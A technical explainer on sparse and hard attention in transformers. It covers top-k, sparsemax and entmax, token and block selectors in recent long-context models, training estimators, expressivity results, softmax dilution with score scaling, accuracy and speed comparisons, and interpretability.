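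Because top-k keeps a fixed number of positions, its output also jumps when two positions swap rank at the cutoff. Suppose the third score rises from 0.5 while the others stay the same. The weights don't change until it passes 1.5, when position 3 takes all of position 2's weight, about 0.38. With values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the four positions, raising the third score from 1.49 to 1.51 moves the output from 13.8 to 17.6. Under sparsemax, where position 3 enters gradually, the same step moves the output only from 14.9 to 15.1.

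The gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Zhao and colleagues treat the k-th largest score as a constant during training, so the derivative is 1 for each kept score and 0 for each discarded score. These values are correct wherever the function has a derivative, but they don't show what would happen if position 3 replaced position 2. As with sparsemax, a position with zero weight gets no gradient through that query, even if attending to it would have been useful.

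A losing position can get back in more easily under top-k attention than under sparsemax. The top-k cut-off is the score of the weakest winner, so if training lowers that score far enough, the next-highest-scoring position replaces that winner. A position can't get back in this way under sparsemax, because a training step on the winners' scores doesn't lower the threshold.

### Selecting before computing attention

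Explicit Sparse Transformer computes every score before it discards most of them. This takes too much computation for very long inputs, so recent language models split the layer into two stages. A lightweight selector picks a set of positions for each query, and ordinary softmax attention then runs over only those positions. Every other position gets a weight of exactly zero, even if the main attention would have given it the highest score.

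The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a selector that picks individual tokens. The method is called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and its selector, the lightning indexer, computes a score for the current token $t$ and each earlier token $s$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s\big).$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are the indexer's small query and key vectors, $j$ runs over its few heads, $w_{t,j}$ is a weight computed from the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and all the main attention heads read from those same tokens.

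The choice of tokens passes no gradient back to the indexer, so DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main attention. It started from a trained model with dense attention and froze everything except the indexer. For each query, it added up each token's attention weights across all heads and rescaled the totals to sum to one. The indexer's loss measured how far the softmax of the index scores was from this target, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

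The gradient of this loss on each index score is the indexer's probability minus the target probability. Suppose the target is the softmax weights of the running example, 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026, and an untrained indexer gives each position 0.25. The gradients are then −0.282, −0.073, 0.131 and 0.224, so a training step raises the first two index scores and lowers the other two. Every position gets a gradient, including those the indexer would have left out.

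That changed after the warm-up, which lasted 1,000 steps and about 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, of 15,000 steps and 944 billion tokens, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained the whole model. The KL loss now covered only the 2,048 selected tokens, so it could not directly correct the indexer for wrongly leaving out a token at that query. The KL loss trained only the indexer, and the language-modelling loss trained only the rest of the model. The indexer therefore learns which tokens the main attention weights most heavily. It learns whether reading another token would have improved the prediction only indirectly, when training changes the main attention.

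### Selecting whole blocks

One reason to select blocks of consecutive tokens is that graphics processors read neighbouring items in memory much faster than scattered ones. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found in *Native Sparse Attention* that neighbouring keys often get similar attention scores, so a block that contains one relevant token often contains several.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI introduced the simplest block selector, *MoBA* (Mixture of Block Attention). It scores each block by the dot product of the query with the average of the block's keys. Each query reads its own block and the k − 1 others with the highest scores. When they converted the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they used blocks of 4,096 tokens and a k of 12, and kept full attention in the last three layers.

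The MoBA selector has no parameters of its own and uses the same queries and keys as the attention. The ordinary loss trains those vectors through the tokens that the query reads, but no gradient passes through the selection itself. Lu and colleagues found that this sometimes worked poorly in fine-tuning on prompt-answer examples. They suspect that the gradients have too few paths back into the prompt, because the loss in such training usually covers only the answer. Using dense attention in the last few layers reduced the problem.

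Averaging a block's keys can hide a good match. Suppose one block has 64 keys, one with a dot product of 10 with the query and the rest with 0, while every key in a second block has 0.5. The averages are 0.16 and 0.5, so the second block is selected, although dense softmax over both blocks would give the single strong key about 99 per cent of the weight. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) describes this flaw and an alternative score from an earlier method called Quest. Quest stores the smallest and largest value of each entry across the block's keys and uses them to compute an upper bound on any key's score. The bound is never lower than any key's actual score, but it can be too high because the extreme values may come from different keys. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, keep the averages but make the blocks smaller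 and mix each key with its neighbours, so that relevant keys cluster together.

Native Sparse Attention scores blocks of tokens using attention weights that the layer already computes. A learned gate combines the outputs of three branches. The compression branch uses a small network to condense each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value, and every query attends to all of these summaries. The selection branch attends to every token in 16 blocks of 64 tokens, and the third branch attends to the latest 512 tokens. To score a block, the layer adds up the query's attention weights on the summaries that overlap it, then adds these totals across a group of heads so that the whole group selects the same blocks.

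The compression branch contributes to the output, so the ordinary loss trains the summaries and the queries directly. Only the step from block scores to the list of blocks lacks a gradient. A losing block's tokens get zero weight in the selection branch, but the block isn't fully excluded, because the softmax over the summaries still gives its summary a positive weight.

Yuan and colleagues chose this design after trying a selector with its own KL loss in a 3-billion-parameter model, where it reached a worse training loss than Native Sparse Attention. They concluded that such auxiliary losses add computation and often harm the model. DeepSeek, where most of them worked, still used a KL loss for the lightning indexer later that year, but that indexer picked tokens and started from a trained dense model. Starting from a dense model isn't essential for using a KL loss, though, since the next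 system used one in a model trained from scratch.

### Selectors in 2026

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind MiniMax-M3, a combination of a lightning-style indexer and block selection. The indexer scores every earlier token with its own small queries and keys. A block's score is the highest token score in it, so one high-scoring token can be enough to get the block selected. Each query reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, for a total of 2,048 tokens as in DeepSeek-V3.2, and each group of heads selects its own blocks.

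Lai and colleagues train the indexer with a KL loss against the group's average attention weights, and they block that loss from reaching the rest of the model. The model uses dense attention for the first few iterations to avoid random selections. One of the 16 slots always goes to the block that contains the query, because a poor selection could otherwise leave out the query's immediate surroundings. MoBA reserves one slot in the same way, and Native Sparse Attention reserves three, so all three systems select some blocks without competition.

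In DeepSeek's next model, some layers compress the stored keys and values along the sequence, then apply DeepSeek Sparse Attention to the compressed entries, together with a small window of recent uncompressed ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Other layers compress much more heavily and attend densely. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries per query and 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. The September 2026 successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), revises the compressed selection and has a hierarchical indexer.

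*SpotAttention* (2026) lets the number of winners vary. It trains a block selector on an existing model using only a KL loss, then keeps blocks by a top-p rule, which adds blocks, largest estimated share first, until their total reaches a set level. On the softmax weights of the running example, a level of 0.9 would keep three positions, or two if the scores doubled. The size of the support therefore depends on the scores, as it does under sparsemax. *SpotAttention* also tests two versions of the loss, one that compares the selector with the main attention over all the keys, and one that compares them over only the selected keys, as in the second stage of DeepSeek's training.

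| System | What a query selects | Selection score | Training of the selector | Heads that share the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Sparse Transformer | k tokens (8 works well) | The attention score itself | Ordinary loss, through the kept tokens | One |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 2,048 tokens in V3.2 | Separate indexer | KL loss against the main attention | All in the layer |
| MoBA | For example, 12 blocks of 4,096 tokens | Query times average key | None of its own | One |
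| Native Sparse Attention | 16 blocks of 64 tokens | Attention to block summaries | Ordinary loss, through the summaries | A group |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | Best token score from a separate indexer | KL loss against the main attention | A group |

All five systems make a separate selection for each query. Lu and colleagues illustrate MoBA with two queries and four blocks. The first query reads blocks 1 and 2 and the second reads blocks 3 and 4, so between them they read every block. When heads share a selection, they read the same positions for a given token, but the next token gets its own selection. Each layer also makes its own selection by default. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), which lists GLM-5 and its successors as other users of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, and its method has a layer reuse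 the selection that an earlier layer computed for the same query.

### Training a layer that reads one position

With k = 1, no score gets any gradient, just as when sparsemax has a single winner. One way around this is to sample the position from a probability distribution. Each draw still gives one position all the weight, but the average loss over draws changes smoothly with the probabilities.

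*Show, Attend and Tell* (Kelvin Xu, Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2015) used soft and hard attention in a network that writes captions for images. The network divided an image into 196 regions and, for each word of the caption, turned the regions' scores into softmax probabilities. The soft version averaged the regions' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, while the hard version used the probabilities to draw one region at random and passed on only that region's vector.

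If reading position $i$ leads to a loss $L_i$, the average loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i$. Its gradient on the score $z_j$ equals the average, over random draws of $i$, of

$$(L_i - b)(\delta_{ij} - p_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is any number that doesn't depend on the draw. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator (the name has nothing to do with attention scores), and in reinforcement learning it is known as REINFORCE. It is unbiased, which means that its average over many draws is exactly right. It needs only the loss that followed each draw, with no derivative through the choice.

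The gradient estimate has high variance. Suppose reading position 3 gives a loss of 9 and reading any other gives 10, with the softmax probabilities of the running example. The true gradient on position 3's score is −0.105, so training should raise the score. With $b = 0$, the estimate is +7.93 on the 12 per cent of draws that land on position 3, and −1.19 on the rest. Drawing position 3 therefore pushes its score down sharply, even though it is the better position, and the estimate is correct only on average. Its standard deviation is 2.95, and it takes about 800 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Setting $b$ to the average loss, 9.88, cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 and the number of draws to about 6.

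Xu and colleagues used a running average of past results for $b$. They also added a term that rewards spread-out probabilities, and half the time they replaced the random draw with the soft average, which made training more robust.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced Gumbel-softmax, which lowers this variance but adds bias. If we add to each score an independent draw from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the position with the highest total is a random draw with exactly the softmax probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces the maximum with a softmax of the totals at temperature $T$, which has a derivative. If the noise is 0.1, −0.5, 1.9 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 1.0, 2.4 and −0.7, and position 3 wins. Its weight is 0.49 at $T = 1$ and 0.95 at $T = 0.1$.

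At any temperature above zero, the layer mixes positions, so training optimises a noisy form of dense attention instead of the hard attention the model will use later. Lowering the temperature shrinks this mismatch but makes the gradients more variable, because they are close to zero for most draws and very large when two totals nearly tie. A common compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it during training.

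The straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, reads a single position when computing the output but uses the derivatives of the soft version when computing the gradient. Losing positions therefore get a weight of exactly zero during training but still receive a gradient. That gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the loss is the squared distance of the output from 20. If position 1 wins, the output is 10, and raising it slightly lowers the loss. The straight-through gradient therefore favours positions with high values. For position 4's score it is −12.5, so gradient descent raises that score, although reading position 4 would give the largest loss, 400. The true gradient of the average loss with respect to that score is +8.6. The two differ in sign because the estimator uses the slope of the loss at the winner's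 value as if it stayed the same all the way to the loser's value.

The long-context selectors select deterministically and avoid these estimators. A separate loss trains some of them to imitate the main attention, and others reuse vectors that the ordinary loss already trains.

### What a strict maximum can compute

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives an exact result about what transformers can compute when they always read the single best position. The network reads a string of letters and answers yes or no at the last position. The language it recognises is the set of strings it accepts.

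The theorem applies to networks in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost. Masking must be strict, so a position can read only positions to one side and never itself. The input must contain no position embeddings, the extra vectors that mark each token's position in a standard transformer. These networks recognise exactly the star-free languages, which one can build from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operator that allows any number of repetitions.

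Some languages with repetition are still star-free. One example is the set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, because these are the strings that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. A hard-attention network can check this in two layers. In the first layer, all earlier positions tie, and a head that breaks ties to the right reads the position just before. The feed-forward network then marks an error where the two letters match or where the string starts with b. In the second layer, the last position checks for marked positions before it, and the network accepts if there are none and the string ends in an unmarked b.

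The set of strings with an even number of a's and no other letters is not star-free, and the network fails to recognize it. Suppose every head attends only to earlier positions. In the first layer, the first position has nothing to attend to and every other position receives an identical vector, so only the first position comes to differ from the rest. The second layer can then distinguish the second position, and each later layer can distinguish one more. After $L$ layers, every position after the $L$-th holds the same vector, so strings of $L+1$ and $L+2$ letters get the same answer even though one length is even and the other odd.

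Yang and colleagues prove the theorem by translating in both directions between these networks and a small programming language, which they show is equivalent to a form of logic that defines the star-free languages. One step depends on attention reading a single position. Each new vector is then a function of the old vector at its own position and at most one other, so a finite set of possible vectors stays finite through every layer, however long the string. Softmax can produce infinitely many vectors across strings of different lengths, because an average over the whole string can reflect the fraction of a's, which has infinitely many possible values. The same reasoning covers attention over exactly k positions but not sparsemax, which can average over any number of tied positions.

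Standard transformers let a position attend to itself. With this masking, the networks can no longer tell a letter from the same letter repeated, so they cannot recognise the language of strings that repeat ab, such as ab and abab. Adding position embeddings that take finitely many values lets the networks recognise more languages. With sine and cosine embeddings whose frequencies are rational numbers, they can recognise even-length strings of a's, but still not strings with an odd number of b's. The original transformer's frequencies were not rational. Each additional layer also makes new languages recognisable.

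The theorem doesn't apply to softmax attention. Yang and colleagues defend hard attention as a model of real transformers partly by arguing that trained networks often concentrate their attention on very few positions. They also note that researchers have constructed softmax transformers that can tell odd counts from even ones, but trained transformers fail to learn the task, so the hard-attention limit may describe trained transformers better than it seems to.

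## Do models with exactly sparse attention perform as well as dense ones?

On inputs of ordinary length, models with exactly sparse attention have mostly performed about as well as models with softmax, better on some tests and worse on others. They can do much better on inputs far longer than the training examples, though the best results combine attention weights of exactly zero with a learned scale for the scores. Sparsemax and entmax still have to score every position, so reductions in computation come mainly from systems that select positions before the main attention runs, such as DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

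### Accuracy on inputs of ordinary length

The captioning network of Xu and colleagues gave an early comparison of soft and hard attention on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Hard attention scored 25.0 and soft attention 24.3 on BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words an output shares with human-written references. On METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, soft attention scored 23.9 and hard attention 23.0. Hard attention performed about as well overall, even though its training signal was much noisier.

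In 2016, Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, and a recurrent network, the type of sequence model that transformers later replaced. Sparsemax attention got 82.20 per cent of the test pairs right, softmax attention 82.08, and the same network without attention 80.99. On the development set, softmax led by 82.86 to 82.52. The test set has about 10,000 pairs, so sparsemax's lead there is about a dozen answers.

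The 2019 experiments of Peters and colleagues look more favourable to sparsity at first. One task was word inflection, in which the model is given "draw" and the tags for a past participle and has to produce "drawn". The network turns scores into weights both in its attention and in the output layer that picks the next character. Peters and colleagues varied the two separately. The table gives the percentage of words the model got right, averaged over 86 languages, with about 10,000 training examples for each.

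| Output layer | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| Sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the output layer. With a softmax output, making only the attention sparse lowered the result by 0.8 to 2.2 points, although it helped by about 0.6 points when there were only about 1,000 examples per language. With a sparse output, the choice of attention changed the result by less than half a point. The output layer's larger effect fits the fact that only this layer has a loss that can push weight towards an answer with zero probability.

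In translation, Peters and colleagues used the same function for the attention and the output, and 1.5-entmax did best in all six language directions. From Romanian to English it scored 30.15 BLEU, against 29.12 for softmax and 29.20 for sparsemax. When they varied only the attention's $\alpha$ on German to English, the gain was very small, while changing the output's $\alpha$ had a clear effect, with the best value near 1.33. Sparse attention at least did not reduce translation quality there, even though 1.5-entmax gave weight to only 5.6 source tokens on average at each step, against 24 for softmax.

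More recent tests use transformers. Gonçalves and colleagues trained two versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, one with softmax and one with 1.5-entmax, on 10 billion tokens with a context of 1,024 tokens. The two performed practically equally. The final validation loss was 3.263 with 1.5-entmax and 3.283 with softmax. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, they scored 30.6 and 30.4 per cent, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

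The text encoders RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave more varied results. Gonçalves and colleagues continued training both models with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax, then tested them on four search collections. ModernBERT with 1.5-entmax beat its softmax version on all four. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on scientific claims (57.7 to 58.4) to 7.6 points on questions about COVID-19 (67.6 to 75.2). Sparsemax also beat softmax on all four, but by less, perhaps because it cut off some relevant positions. RoBERTa, which reads only 512 tokens at a time, was better with 1.5-entmax on two collections and slightly worse on the other two. On long legal documents, RoBERTa with 1.5-entmax was about a point ahead of softmax at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, level at 4,096, and 0.6 points behind at 8,192.

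These results show that a model can usually learn to work with attention weights of exactly zero, but not that the zeros generally improve accuracy at ordinary input lengths. In some studies of summarisation and image classification, sparse or hard attention reduced accuracy.

### How softmax dilutes the best match

We have better reason to expect sparse attention to help on long inputs. Suppose one position scores 5 and the $n$ others score 0. Softmax gives the best position a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + n)$, where $e^5$ is about 148.

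| Rivals | Softmax | Top-8 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.955 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.955 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.955 | 1 |

The best position and its match to the query are the same in every row. Under softmax, each rival has a tiny weight, but together they take almost all the weight. The best position's lead of 5 exceeds the margins of both sparsemax and 1.5-entmax, so either gives it all the weight. Top-8 attention, with ties broken so that exactly eight positions remain, leaves the best position only seven rivals at any length.

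Keeping more positions limits the dilution of attention but doesn't remove it. If a selector keeps 2,048 positions, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, and the best position is among them, softmax over those positions gives it a weight of 0.068, whether the input holds ten thousand tokens or a million. That is much more than the 0.00015 it would get from softmax over a million tokens, but the layer's output is still mostly an average of irrelevant values.

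The example also favours sparsemax, because every rival scores far below the best position. If there are 10,000 rivals and they score 4.9 instead of 0, sparsemax gives the best position a weight of 0.100 and spreads the other 90 per cent over the rivals. That is still far better than softmax, which gives the best position 0.0001, but sparsemax gives no position a weight of zero when the scores are this close.

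### Formal results on sharpness

The dilution in the table is a general property of softmax, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp and the average isn't. If all scores lie within a range of width $\delta$ and the temperature is $\theta$, each of the $n$ softmax weights satisfies

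$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

With $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, every weight therefore shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$.

The bound requires scores that stay within a fixed range, and their main theorem shows that the scores in an ordinary transformer do. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many input vectors. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions and attention layers take weighted averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region however long the input is. The queries, keys and scores are therefore bounded too, and every weight in every head that attends to the whole input approaches zero as the input grows. The scores are not bounded in models that add a penalty on distant positions that grows without limit.

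How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.69 across the heads, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78. At that length and temperature 1, a head with the average spread could give its best position at most about 7 per cent of the weight, while the head with the widest spread could give it more than 99 per cent. The theorem applies to both heads, but only the first is close to the problem at 4,000 tokens.

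They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. Each set used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent at 16 items, 53.8 at 1,024, and 12.4 at 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out, without retraining, raised accuracy to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and 14.0 at 16,384. These gains were statistically significant but recovered little of the lost accuracy.

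Veličković and colleagues argue that setting the temperature to zero in a trained model, which would put all the weight on one position, would make accuracy worse. A softmax head can become sharp only by enlarging its query and key matrices, and large matrices encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the highest score. A strict maximum then reads only the wrong item, whereas softmax would have mixed in some of the right one. The same problem applies to any function that returns exact zeros. Sparsemax can stop many lower-scoring items from diluting the weight on the right one, but it can't correct a bad ranking.

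Vasylenko and colleagues proved a corresponding result for entmax, using the entropy of the weights divided by its largest possible value, $\log n$. This ratio is 0 when one position has all the weight and 1 when all positions share it equally. For softmax with bounded scores, it always approaches 1 as the input grows. For entmax, it stays at or below $\beta$ if the support grows no faster than $n^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the support at 10,000 positions would be at most about 100. Entmax can therefore stay concentrated on a long input, depending on how many positions score close to the top.

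### Repairing softmax by scaling the scores

The dispersion theorem holds the temperature fixed. If a model multiplies its scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input, softmax can stay sharp without any zeros. Suppose the factor is $\gamma \log n$ and the best position leads $n$ rivals by $\Delta$. The best position's exponential then exceeds each rival's by a factor of $e^{\gamma \Delta \log n} = n^{\gamma\Delta}$, so the ratio of its weight to that of all the rivals together is

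$$\frac{n^{\gamma\Delta}}{n} = n^{\gamma\Delta - 1}.$$

When $\gamma\Delta$ is above 1, the best position's share grows towards 1 as the input gets longer. When it is below 1, the share still shrinks towards 0. The table applies this to the example, with $\gamma$ set so that the scores are unchanged at 100 rivals, doubled at 10,000 and tripled at a million.

| Rivals | Lead of 5 | Lead of 4.605 | Lead of 4 |
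|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.5 | 0.353 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 0.5 | 0.230 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.766 | 0.5 | 0.140 |

The repair works for a lead of 5 but only slows the decline for a lead of 4, where 0.140 is still far better than the 0.00005 that unscaled softmax would give.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that the same boundary applies to a simplified layer. They use the token vectors themselves as queries, keys and values, and assume that every token has similarity 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, so the lead is $1 - \rho$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention becomes uniform and, without a residual connection, the layer maps all the tokens to the same direction in one step. If $\gamma$ is above the boundary, each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing, so too much scaling is also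 harmful, at least in this model. At the boundary, each token puts half its weight on itself and the rest on the others. With $\rho = 0.5$, the boundary is $\gamma = 2$, and the layer raises the similarity between two tokens from 0.5 to 0.8. The logarithmic rate still holds when the similarities vary within a range, and it matches the scaling in Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba.

The right rate is less settled than this suggests. The method YaRN, for extending a model's context, uses $(\log n)^2$, and analyses that treat scores as random draws from a bell curve arrive at $\sqrt{\log n}$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting rivals. Let $N(t)$ be the number of positions whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical scale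 is the largest value of

$$\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

over all gaps $t$. They prove that if the scale grows more slowly than this, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes, and if it grows faster, one position ends up with essentially all the weight.

In the running example, 10,000 rivals at a gap of 5 give a critical scale of $\log(10{,}001)/5 = 1.84$. Unscaled scores have a scale of 1, well below this. Another 20 positions only 1 below the top would, on their own, give a critical scale of $\log(21)/1 = 3.04$, so 20 close rivals require more scaling than 10,000 distant ones. The number of tokens alone can't determine the right factor, since two queries over the same input may have very different numbers of close rivals.

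Hayase and Karakida checked this on two real models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs longer than its 8,192-token training window and tried factors of the form $(\log n)^\xi$. The best exponent was between 2 and 2.5, compared with the model's default of 1. In a 124-million-parameter GPT that learned a separate factor for each context length, the best-fitting exponent was 0.4 to 0.5. Another theoretical analysis, *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), likewise concludes that the competing laws reflect different arrangements of scores, particularly how densely keys crowd around the query. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own factors, the heads developed clearly different patterns, and a simple $\log n$ rule fitted many of them poorly.

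Scaling therefore overcomes the formal objection to softmax only if the scale suits the query, and no simple rule based on length gives such a scale. Entmax's behaviour on long inputs also depends on the scale of the scores, because its margin is fixed.

### Zeros and scaling on long inputs

Vasylenko and colleagues compared the two remedies. They trained four language models of 420 million parameters, each on 7 billion tokens with a context of 2,048 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens. The first used plain softmax, the second used Scalable-Softmax (SSMax), which scales the scores by $\log n$ and a factor learned for each head, and the third used plain 1.5-entmax. The fourth used ASEntmax, which is 1.5-entmax with a scale that each head computes for each query.

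The table shows results at 16,384 tokens, eight times the training length. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. In the retrieval test, the model must find a short piece of information hidden in a long, simple text.

| Attention | Perplexity, ArXiv papers | Perplexity, PubMed papers | Retrieval, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.71 | 18.23 | 0.8 |
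| SSMax | 12.31 | 14.72 | 75.2 |
| 1.5-entmax | 10.07 | 13.02 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 10.01 | 12.90 | 97.4 |

Only entmax with an adaptive scale does well on both perplexity and retrieval. Switching from softmax to entmax accounts for almost all of the improvement in perplexity, and the scale adds little. In retrieval, entmax without the scale is useless at this length, while softmax with it gets three quarters of the answers right.

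One can't tell, though, how much of the rise from 75.2 per cent with SSMax to 97.4 per cent with ASEntmax comes from ASEntmax's zeros. ASEntmax also has a more flexible scale, which varies with the query, and the comparison includes no softmax model with the same flexible scale. At 4,096 tokens, plain entmax scored 89.0 per cent in retrieval, below softmax's 94.2. On a harder version of the retrieval test, ASEntmax reached only 25.4 per cent at 8,192 tokens, against 14.8 for SSMax and 0 for softmax.

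At ordinary lengths the four models again performed about equally. ASEntmax did best on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage (34.3 per cent against 30.9 for softmax), and softmax was slightly ahead on physical common sense. On three of the other tests, all four models scored close to chance.

Small transformers trained on synthetic tasks show the same pattern more clearly. In one task, models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to look up several keys in a list and return their values. At 4,096 tokens, softmax got 97.8 per cent right and plain entmax 92.7 per cent. At 65,536 tokens, softmax got 3.0 per cent, entmax 9.3, SSMax 26.7 and ASEntmax 95.3. Top-k attention with k = 32 got only 6.2 per cent at 256 tokens, so limiting the number of winners did not help the model find the right ones.

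The methods rank differently on other tasks. In reversing a sequence, softmax and SSMax both scored zero at twice the training length, while top-k scored 98.7 and ASEntmax 99.8. In copying, SSMax was best, with 95.8 per cent at 64 times the training length, against 86.6 for ASEntmax and 85.5 for softmax. No method could sort lists eight times as long as those in training.

There is good evidence that exact zeros help small models on inputs much longer than those they trained on, provided the scale of the scores also adapts. It is an open question whether the benefit persists in today's large systems, which are much bigger than a 420-million-parameter model trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens and train on much longer inputs. One of the researchers who ran the comparison also helped to develop entmax.

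### Where the savings in computation come from

Zeros save computation only if the model can skip the work needed to produce them. Entmax can't skip most of it, because it needs the scores to find the threshold. In 2019, the translation model of Peters and colleagues trained at about 13,000 words per second with the exact algorithm for 1.5-entmax, compared with 14,500 for softmax and 10,500 for entmax computed by bisection.

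AdaSplash, a fast implementation of entmax from 2025, narrowed the gap in speed and memory between sparse and dense attention. In Gonçalves and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a training step took 1.03 seconds with AdaSplash and 0.98 seconds with softmax and FlashAttention-2, and both needed 52.5 GB of memory. Earlier implementations of entmax took 3.61 seconds with sorting and 7.78 seconds with bisection, and needed over 70 GB. The sparse model therefore took about 5 per cent longer per step than the dense one, with about the same accuracy.

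Gonçalves and colleagues showed that AdaSplash can be faster than FlashAttention-2 when the weights are very sparse, using random inputs of up to 64,000 tokens that they deliberately made highly sparse. The gain comes from skipping all-zero blocks, so it depends on where the zeros fall as well as on how many there are. A block of 64 queries by 64 keys holds 4,096 weights. If 1 per cent of all weights were non-zero and they fell at random, the chance that a block is all zeros would be $0.99^{4096}$, or about $10^{-18}$, and the model could skip practically nothing. Real attention patterns are more clustered, but having 99 per cent zeros still doesn't cut the work by 99 per cent.

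Selectors such as the one in DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduce computation much more, because the main attention never computes scores for the positions they leave out. At position 100,000 of an input, the main attention attends to 2,048 of the earlier tokens, about 2 per cent. The selector still scores every earlier token, so total computation still grows with the square of the input length, but each of its scores takes much less computation than one in the main attention.

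DeepSeek reports that sparse attention reduces accuracy only slightly. It matched the training of its experimental sparse model, V3.2-Exp, to that of the dense model before it, V3.1-Terminus. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the sparse model scored 89.3 against the dense model's 88.4 on one and 83.6 against 86.1 on the other. DeepSeek cut the price of using the model by more than half. It published the weights of both models, so outsiders can rerun the comparison.

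Yuan and colleagues tested Native Sparse Attention by training a sparse and a dense model from scratch, each with 27 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The two performed similarly on general benchmarks. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the sparse model averaged 0.469 and the dense one 0.437. At 64,000 tokens, the sparse model computed attention up to 9 times faster in the forward pass and 6 times faster in the backward pass. For MoBA, Lu and colleagues reported training losses within 0.001 of full attention and a speed-up of up to 6.5 times at 10 million tokens. All three methods are meant to reduce the computation needed for long inputs while maintaining quality, and by their developers' figures they do.

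A model that matches a dense one on standard benchmarks may still be weaker on other tasks, as the Chinese company MiniMax found with a different kind of efficient attention. Its earlier models mixed softmax attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the past instead of selecting from it. The company returned to full softmax attention for MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. Its engineers explained that the mixture had kept up with full attention on the usual tests but was weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models. With MiniMax-M3, the company replaced full attention again, this time with block selection.

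## Is sparse attention easier to interpret than softmax?

Sparse attention weights are easier to read than softmax weights, but they don't reliably show which inputs drove the model's output. They are more useful for finding out what an attention head does, particularly when every attention layer in the model is sparse. "Interpretable" can mean any of these things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

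Sparse attention weights are easier to read than softmax weights. A softmax head gives every word some weight, so listing the words it attended to requires choosing a cut-off, whereas with a sparse head the list is the words with nonzero weight. Treviso and Martins (2020) found in *The Explanation Game* that on IMDb film reviews, a classifier with sparsemax attention gave weight to 12.9 words on average, and one with 1.5-entmax gave weight to 28.2.

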